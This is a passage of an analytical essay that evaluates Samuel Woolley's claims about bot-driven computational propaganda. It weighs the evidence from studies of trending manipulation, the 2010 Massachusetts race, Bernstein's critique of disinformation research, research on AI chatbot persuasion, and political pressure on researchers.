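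Woolley proposed looking instead at harm to particular groups and at second-order effects, an idea he credited to Kate Starbird, a University of Washington researcher known for her work on online rumours. His clearest example of group harm was the harassment of journalists in countries such as Turkey, Libya and Myanmar. He said that bots and coordinated human accounts had driven some journalists and activists off social media, damaged their mental health and contributed to physical harm.

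This is the best part of his answer. Abusive messages leave a record, and researchers can see when a journalist stops posting and ask why. They can show harm without showing that an election would have gone differently. It is harder to separate the effect of the bots from that of the people attacking alongside them, and Woolley gave Hendrix no figures.

He was less convincing when he said that researchers who focus on subgroups will "find an impact right away". Anyone who examines enough subgroups will find an apparent impact by chance. Eady and colleagues found two statistically significant results among their tests of attitudes and polarization, about as many as chance would produce. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing the subgroup in advance, which is easy with targeted journalists because the attacks determine who belongs to the group.

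### From bots to the news

The main second-order effect Woolley describes works through ranking systems and the press. Bots and sock puppets post about a topic until a platform's software lists it as trending. Journalists see the list and report on the topic, and the public then takes it to be popular. In his March 2023 interview with Democracy Paradox, Woolley said that people often told him they would never fall for a bot. He answered that the makers of many bots are trying to influence the algorithms and don't build them to talk to people at all. This argument deals well with the objection that bots are unconvincing, but each step in the sequence needs its own evidence.

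Bots can almost certainly raise the volume of posts on a topic. It is less certain that they prompt people to post as well, because the economists' finding of two extra human tweets for each pro-Leave bot tweet is a correlation. The results barely changed when the economists accounted for news stories that might have prompted both bots and people to post, but their measure of news would have missed anything users reacted to before the press covered it.

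Strong evidence shows that fake accounts can create trends. In *Ephemeral Astroturfing Attacks* (2021), Elmas, Overdorf and colleagues identified more than 19,000 fake Twitter trends promoted by over 108,000 accounts, and calculated that such trends made up at least 20 per cent of the global top ten. Gorodnichenko and colleagues also state that bots can exploit trending algorithms, but their source is Woolley and Howard, so they add no independent support.

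Woolley's own example is weaker. He told Hendrix that on the day of the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, bots and sock puppets promoted a hashtag calling the survivor David Hogg a "crisis actor", and that it became YouTube's top trend later that day. But a video making the claim topped the list a week after the shooting, and its ranking does not prove that bots put it there. YouTube said its system had misclassified the video because it contained footage from a news organisation.

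Journalists sometimes repeat material from fake accounts. *The Wolves in Sheep's Clothing* (2020), by Lukito and colleagues, found that American news outlets had quoted tweets from the Internet Research Agency, mostly presenting them as the opinions of ordinary people. These false identities got into the news through individual tweets, not trending lists. Bot makers told Woolley that their goal was to get a well-placed person to repeat a message. That is useful evidence of their aims, but they had an interest in sounding effective.

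Woolley supported the last step by telling Democracy Paradox that research bears out a bandwagon effect, though he did not name a study. One study that supports him is *Social Influence Bias* (2013), in which Muchnik, Aral and Taylor randomly gave some comments on a news site a single fake positive vote. This raised the comments' final ratings by 25 per cent on average. False popularity can therefore produce real approval, at least for comments on a website, but people's opinions of a candidate they already know may be much harder to change.

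Some evidence supports each step, but the studies cover different platforms, topics and kinds of account. None follows a single message from a group of bots to a trending list, into the news and on to a change in public opinion. If each step succeeds only occasionally, the whole sequence will be rare.

### The Massachusetts Senate race

Woolley's most frequent example is the 2010 special election for Ted Kennedy's old Senate seat in Massachusetts, which he cited in his 2020 review and in both 2023 interviews. In his account, Tea Party activists used bots to accuse the Democratic candidate, Martha Coakley, of being anti-Catholic. Ordinary users and influencers took up the accusation, and then newspapers wrote about it. He told Hendrix that the activists had built "several hundred bot campaigns", which made it look as if hundreds of people were making the accusation.

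The computer scientists Panagiotis Metaxas and Eni Mustafaraj documented the episode in *From Obscurity to Prominence in Minutes* (2010) and reported much smaller numbers. They found that nine accounts, all created within 13 minutes, sent 929 tweets to 573 users in a little over two hours before Twitter suspended the accounts. They traced the operation to the American Future Fund, a conservative group in Iowa, and estimated that the messages could have reached about 60,000 people through retweets.

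The smaller numbers do not weaken Woolley's theory and arguably support it, since nine accounts reached a potential audience of 60,000 with very little effort. But they make him a less reliable guide to the case. Metaxas and Mustafaraj were also concerned with Google's search results rather than the trending lists he usually describes. Google had recently begun to show new tweets in those results, so someone looking up Coakley could see the accusation without using Twitter.

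Woolley told Democracy Paradox that Coakley "ended up losing the race" and that media organisations had picked up the bots' message. Both may be true without the tweets having caused either. The day before the tweets, Coakley had said in a radio interview that people with religious objections to emergency contraception probably should not work in emergency rooms. Reporters could have covered that remark without seeing the bots' tweets. She lost by about five points, and a count of tweets cannot show how many votes, if any, the nine accounts changed. A listener could easily conclude from Woolley's account that the bots made her lose, though he did not say so outright.

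### Is the question unanswerable?

Eady and colleagues partly answered the question that Woolley calls unanswerable. Twitter had identified the Russian accounts, so anonymity did not prevent the researchers from putting limits on the likely effect. Woolley also told Democracy Paradox that propaganda often aims to make people apathetic or angry instead of winning votes for a candidate. The study has some bearing on that argument, because one of its measures counted people who abandoned Clinton for a third party or stayed at home. That measure showed no benefit to Trump either. Woolley's point about anonymity still holds for accounts that no platform has identified, and for campaigns spread across several sites.

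A more basic limit of such studies favours Woolley. They compare people who saw more propaganda with people who saw less. If bots push a story into the national news, it reaches both groups, and the comparison misses its effect. A finding that exposure to particular accounts changed nothing therefore cannot rule out that bots had an effect through the news.

But showing an indirect effect still requires a comparison with what would have happened without the bots. Researchers could compare news coverage of topics that bots barely pushed onto a trending list with coverage of similar topics that just missed it. They could also compare how much journalists publish before and after an attack with the output of colleagues who were not attacked. Platforms hold much of the necessary data, so such studies are difficult for outsiders but not impossible in principle.

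Woolley has not said what result would change his mind. The case for the indirect route would be much weaker if topics that narrowly made the list got no more coverage than those that missed it, or if news reports usually came before the bot activity. His claim about silencing would be weaker if journalists under attack kept posting and publishing as much as their colleagues, although the abuse would still be a harm.

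## Does the criticism of disinformation research apply to Woolley's work on propaganda?

Eady and colleagues tested whether Russian posts had changed people's views, and the journalist Joseph Bernstein asked why so many people had assumed that they would. In *Bad News*, an essay for Harper's Magazine, Bernstein (2021) gave the name "Big Disinfo" to the academics, reporters and think tanks that took up the subject of disinformation after 2016, and he argued that their work rested on weak assumptions. He did not name Woolley or the Oxford project, and Woolley does not appear to have answered him by name. The essay therefore applies to Woolley only to the extent that he shares the assumptions it criticizes.

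### Bernstein's objections and the replies

Bernstein complained that the field had never agreed on its terms. He cited a 2018 literature review that had found no common definitions of disinformation, misinformation, fake news or online propaganda. At their crudest, he wrote, such words meant "things I disagree with". Later work supports him. The Pulitzer Center reports that 150 misinformation experts surveyed in 2023 often could not agree on which kinds of content counted. *False memories to fake news*, a 2026 paper on the history of the term "misinformation", criticises the common shortcut of counting posts that link to websites known to be unreliable, which misses every falsehood that comes without such a link.

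Pasquetto, Lim and Bradshaw (2024), in *Misinformed about misinformation*, considered this the easiest criticism to address, because researchers can state what they counted and how far their findings apply. Bradshaw also led Oxford's survey of government campaigns. The paper pointed out that a study counting only false claims from clickbait sites will find that most people see very little misinformation, while a study that includes hyperpartisan material from mainstream outlets will find a much larger problem. A field can use several definitions as long as nobody cites a result about one kind of content as if it covered another. Reporters did something similar when they called Oxford's "highly automated accounts" "bots".

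The essay mainly objected to what Bernstein called a harm model, the assumption that bad information damages people much as smoking causes cancer. He cited a 2017 study from Stanford and New York University, which calculated that if one fake news article persuaded people about as well as one television campaign advertisement, the articles in its database would have moved vote shares by hundredths of a percentage point. He did not treat this as proof, and he thought that particular kinds of people do respond to particular kinds of propaganda in particular situations.

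In *Political misinformation, and a matter of scale* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2021), Mathew Ingram replied that Bernstein had underrated scale. He accepted that people used the terms loosely, but argued that Benjamin Franklin's fake newspaper had no recommendation algorithm to send it to millions of readers. He pointed to Facebook posts about the Rohingya before and during the genocide in Myanmar, and to WhatsApp rumours in India that had reportedly led to dozens of deaths. These cases are a good reason to study propaganda, though they do not show how much it added to existing hatreds.

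Stein argued in *A corrective to the disinfo corrective* that information technology had probably changed who could gain political power, because far-right propagandists had used every earlier mass medium without reaching the mainstream. That history is doubtful, since Senator Joseph McCarthy was not a marginal figure in the 1950s.

Pasquetto and colleagues answered better by asking when and how misinformation affects people instead of whether it does. This is close to Bernstein's own view. His objection is strong against anyone who assumes the harm, but much weaker against researchers who compare exposed and unexposed people, as epidemiologists did to show that smoking was dangerous.

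The essay's most original argument was that critics who credit Facebook with swinging elections are repeating its sales pitch, since the company makes its money by telling advertisers that it can influence its users. Bernstein relied heavily on *Subprime Attention Crisis*, a 2020 book by Tim Hwang, a former head of public policy at Google. Hwang argued that online advertisements are much less effective than their buyers think, partly because the people who click on them are often loyal customers who would have bought the product anyway. Three years earlier, Hwang and Woolley had co-written the Slate article about Trump's suspicious followers.

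Techdirt's *Most Information About Disinformation Is Misinformation*, a sympathetic reading of the essay, noted the paradox that if questionable studies convinced the public that people are easy to manipulate, then at least one piece of manipulation worked. Facebook's interests are also less simple than Bernstein suggested. On the Lawfare podcast episode *The Disinformation Industrial Complex*, he discussed finding that Facebook's own public relations staff had cited him. A company accused of damaging democracy benefits from doubts about its power, even if its sales team would prefer customers to believe in it, so Facebook's interests can't show whether the influence is real.

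Bernstein also thought the alarm gave authority back to institutions that had been losing it. He listed Harvard, Stanford and The New York Times among the most influential publishers on disinformation, and wrote that their experts "don't have special access to the fabric of reality". His best example was Facebook's ban on posts claiming that the coronavirus was man-made. Many disinformation specialists had asked for such bans. Facebook lifted this one in 2021, as scientists began to concede that an accidental lab leak was possible.

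Stein answered that treating the whole field as theatre for the establishment is as simplistic as blaming everything on social media. Pasquetto and colleagues recommended that researchers say openly what they take to be true and why. That would make mistakes easier to spot, though it would not stop a platform from acting on them. The coronavirus case shows the danger of ruling on an unsettled question, but it is not evidence that researchers cannot recognise a plain falsehood.

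### Criticism from inside the field

Camargo and Simon (2022), both affiliated with Woolley's former institute, the Oxford Internet Institute, raised some of the same complaints. In *Mis- and disinformation studies are too big to fail*, they cited Bernstein and listed the field's vague terms and sometimes simplistic view of media effects among the criticisms it had to take seriously, although they did not endorse every one.

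Camargo and Simon raised problems that Bernstein had treated only briefly or not at all. Researchers concentrated on the United States and on Twitter, where data were easy to get. They neglected race, class and power. Funders and the press rewarded fast, striking results over careful ones, and some governments used alarm about disinformation as an excuse for laws restricting free speech. Camargo and Simon wanted researchers to learn the history of propaganda studies, to look beyond English-speaking countries, and to try adversarial collaborations, in which people who disagree design a study together.

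Woolley does well by several of these standards. He has interviewed people in many countries and takes the history seriously. But the November 2016 memo, which came out nine days after the election and gave no error rate, is a good example of the fast work that worried the critics. They also asked qualitative researchers to be more accepting of randomised trials and computational models, whereas Woolley has said it is impossible to answer whether propaganda changed votes.

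### Studying propaganda instead of disinformation

Woolley holds a chair in Disinformation Studies at Pittsburgh, but he prefers to say that he studies propaganda. He told Hendrix that he was interested in "power and intent and who was behind all of this stuff". He wanted to study how people produce propaganda, and he placed his work in a tradition that runs from Walter Lippmann in the 1920s to Edward Herman and Noam Chomsky. Herman and Chomsky's *Manufacturing Consent* (1988) described five filters on the news: ownership, advertising, sourcing, organised complaints and anti-communism. In the review *Samuel Woolley, Manufacturing Consensus*, Park (2026) writes that Woolley's 2023 book adds a sixth filter, the automated and anonymous manipulation of social media.

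This approach largely avoids the charge of policing truth. A researcher can show that one person runs a hundred accounts without deciding whether anything they post is true, because the deception lies in pretending to be a hundred people. Woolley also told Hendrix that he understood people's qualms about judging the quality of information, and that research sorting news sites into good and bad would always be biased. He was answering a type of objection and named no critic. The charge still partly applies, because the definition of computational propaganda that he and Howard adopted in 2017 requires the material to be misleading, and somebody has to decide whether it is.

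Woolley has more trouble with the charge of assuming influence. Using the older word "propaganda" does not help, because early students of propaganda assumed more influence than almost anyone since. *From Panic to Policy* (Wilde, 2024) recounts how Lippmann and his contemporaries believed that the media worked directly and powerfully on an unstable public, and how later scholars gradually gave up trying to show that audiences respond uniformly to a message. Woolley's phrase "manufacturing consensus" has a similar weakness, because it describes a successful campaign and fits badly when a campaign fools nobody.

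Woolley has also made claims about effects. In September 2024, according to the Strauss Center's *Deepfakes* (2024), he told the Texas television station KXAN that the more people hear something repeated, "as with advertisements", the more likely it is to stick in their minds, whether or not they believe it. Bernstein distrusted this comparison with advertising, and people can remember a claim without it changing how they vote. In 2025 Woolley criticised Meta for ending its fact-checking programme. According to the University of Pittsburgh's *DisInformation Studies Chair Sam Woolley in the News*, he said that removing such checks can increase polarization, anger, loneliness and depression. It mentions research but identifies no study. These claims are broad, although he had told Hendrix that it would always be hard to talk about impact in general terms.

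In the same interview, Woolley told Hendrix that the hype around disinformation research was "a little bit overblown", but that propaganda was a massive problem around the world. Both can be true, since people can exaggerate a serious problem. But he did not say which claims had gone too far, or whether they included the Oxford project's.

### What bot makers can tell a researcher

The advertising argument is most useful when applied to Woolley's sources. Bernstein described how Vance Packard's 1957 bestseller *The Hidden Persuaders* frightened Americans about advertising with material from motivation researchers, who wanted to look clairvoyant. Packard admitted that some of them oversold themselves. Some of Woolley's interviewees sold online manipulation for a living and had the same reason to exaggerate.

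He knows this, and told Hendrix that he had met "a lot of arrogance" and "a lot of bragging", and that some people were proud of having become rich. When bot makers grew more cautious after 2016, he used LinkedIn to find former employees of the companies involved, and he also talked to people in prison for this kind of work. He said that each source had its drawbacks and that he had to separate people's biases from what had actually happened. That is the right aim, but an interviewer can achieve it only when there is other evidence to check the story against.

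His account of India shows how the difficulty varies. Interviewees told his team that volunteers for the governing Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) used racks of mobile phones to post in WhatsApp groups as members. When WhatsApp limited forwarding to slow the spread of false material, the BJP gained an advantage because its people were already inside the groups and its rivals' were not. If several volunteers described the same routine, that would be good evidence of the method, which a researcher probably couldn't have discovered by counting posts. The interviewees also said that the party reached millions of groups. That number needs outside confirmation, and even if correct, it would not show how many votes the messages won.

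Interviews can also establish what propagandists want and who pays them. Park mentions a man called "Hernan", whom political campaigns pay for the use of up-and-coming influencers' accounts. A payment to someone like Hernan proves that a campaign thought the service was worth buying, but not that the campaign was right. "Jane", a Republican staff member, told Woolley and Guilbeault that bots were a waste of money. Her account is better evidence about effectiveness than those of most bot makers, because she had nothing to sell.

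Park praised the book's portraits of the people behind the technology but sometimes found it difficult to judge how large these campaigns were compared with genuine political movements, because Woolley declined to count bots. He suggested checking the anecdotes against bot-detection data. Given Botometer's record, that could make things worse. Invoices, leaked instructions and the lists of accounts that platforms remove would be better checks.

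### From bots to influencers and chat apps

Woolley's later research depends less on telling bots from people. He told Hendrix that campaigns were paying "nano-influencers", people with fewer than about 10,000 followers, and giving them scripts and hashtags to use. He told Democracy Paradox that coordinated influencers were almost the next logical step in computational propaganda. Platforms can delete bots without much argument, but influencers are real people with a claim to free speech, and their payments are usually hidden from the platform.

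Influencers' posts are a good subject for Woolley's methods because the key question is whether somebody paid for them, and the people involved can answer it. He gave less support for his suggestion that small influencers have more psychological impact because their followings are so specific. Followers may well trust these influencers more than an anonymous account, but they may also have followed them because they already agreed with them.

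Encrypted messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Signal are harder to study from outside because researchers cannot collect private messages as they once collected tweets. Woolley, Inga Trauthig and Mariana Olaizola Rosenblat combined interviews with a survey of 4,500 messaging app users in nine countries for the report *Covert Campaigns*, which Woolley announced in *Chat apps and Voter Manipulation*. Unlike interviews with propagandists, a survey gives some idea of how common an experience is, but it depends on users noticing and remembering the propaganda.

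Woolley's next book, *Encrypted Propaganda*, written with Trauthig, continues this work. It draws on some 180 interviews in fourteen countries with propagandists, activists and other users of encrypted apps, and it treats the apps as tools for free speech as well as for manipulation. The University of Chicago Press lists the book for April 2027, so reviewers have not yet tested its argument in public. It should answer one of Park's complaints, that the 2023 book covered encrypted apps only briefly.

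### The dispute over generative AI

Park also found little about generative AI (systems that produce text, images or video on request) in the 2023 book. Woolley was not especially alarmed by it at the time. In March 2023 he told Democracy Paradox that artificially intelligent bots were "not particularly intelligent most of the time" and that even ChatGPT left detectable signs. Bots that use language models now evade the usual detectors, so his remark about detection is out of date.

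Later that year, Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, considered whether generative AI would increase the quantity, quality or personalisation of misinformation, and argued that such fears were overblown. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's summary, they argued that more polished content may look less authentic, that a better text generator does not give propagandists a better way to target people, and that most recipients ignore targeted messages anyway. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, added that the large effects predicted for the 2024 elections did not happen.

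Woolley has expressed a similar view of the short term, despite his comments on deepfakes. In *AI's Real Dangers for Democracy*, an October 2025 essay in the Journal of Democracy, he argued that the real concerns were longer term than recent worries about generative AI, and that AI's effects on democracy were a matter of choice.

Two sets of experiments published in December 2025 make it harder to dismiss persuasion by AI. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had Americans talk to a chatbot before the 2024 presidential election. A chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale of support, and one arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. Similar experiments in Canada and Poland moved opposing voters by around 10 points.

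In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain, on 707 political issues. Special training and instructions made the models much more persuasive, mainly by getting them to supply more information, but also made them less accurate. Personalisation mattered less, as Simon, Altay and Mercier had expected.

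But a test conversation is different from a social media feed. The participants had agreed to take part, gave the chatbot several minutes of attention, and heard nobody argue against it. The chatbot could also respond to each person's doubts. On a feed, users can scroll past a message in a second. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that a conversation persuaded people considerably more than a short written message did. Their results therefore apply more to chatbots that people choose to consult than to bots posting on X. The argument about inattention still has force for feeds, but it is a poor reason to be complacent about chatbots.

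Neither side of this dispute has tested the process that matters most to Woolley, in which fake accounts make a topic look popular and news outlets then spread it. Boston Global Forum's *When Virality Is The Message* (2026) summarises an essay by the researcher Renée DiResta, who argues that AI propaganda is now often designed to go viral rather than to persuade. People share it because it is funny or shocking, whether or not they believe it. If she is right, AI may be most useful to propagandists for cheaply producing eye-catching posts from accounts that look like different people. To test this, researchers would have to find out whether such accounts get topics onto trending lists and into the news more often than older bots did.

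### Political pressure on researchers

While scholars argued about evidence, American politicians and litigants were putting political and legal pressure on researchers. In July 2023 the American Political Science Association (APSA, 2023) condemned a legal campaign of subpoenas and information requests against people who had studied disinformation in the 2020 election, and called the accusation that their research served political censorship demonstrably false. Pasquetto and colleagues wrote that lawsuits had led to the closure of academic institutions. Jackson and Iyer (2025), in *Fantasy Becomes Reality as Trump Takes Revenge on Disinformation Researchers*, traced the campaign to conservative anger over how platforms had moderated posts about the pandemic, the 2020 election and the Capitol riot.

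Bernstein, Camargo and Simon asked whether the field's claims were sound, and researchers can answer them with better definitions and studies. A subpoena, however, takes up a researcher's time whether the work is good or bad. Both kinds of critic are concerned about censorship, as are some of the researchers. Bernstein warned that governments were using laws against "fake news" to arrest dissidents and journalists. Pasquetto and colleagues later reported that governments had arrested or imprisoned more than 120 journalists under such laws since 2016.

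When Hendrix asked him in January 2023 about the pressure, Woolley said it did not surprise him, because the work was "inherently political" and some of the people who had gained from manipulation were "lashing out". That may explain some of the politicians' behaviour, but it would not answer Bernstein or Camargo and Simon, and Woolley did not use it to answer them. In the same reply he acknowledged the qualms about rating information and said researchers had to be careful about what they claimed.

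By 2025 Woolley was more worried. After the Trump administration removed historical and educational material from the White House website, he told The New York Times that getting rid of public records and of people who study influence operations was "a kind of censorship by omission", according to the University of Pittsburgh. Sceptics of his work have reason to share that worry, because they need the same records and the same kind of researchers to test his claims.
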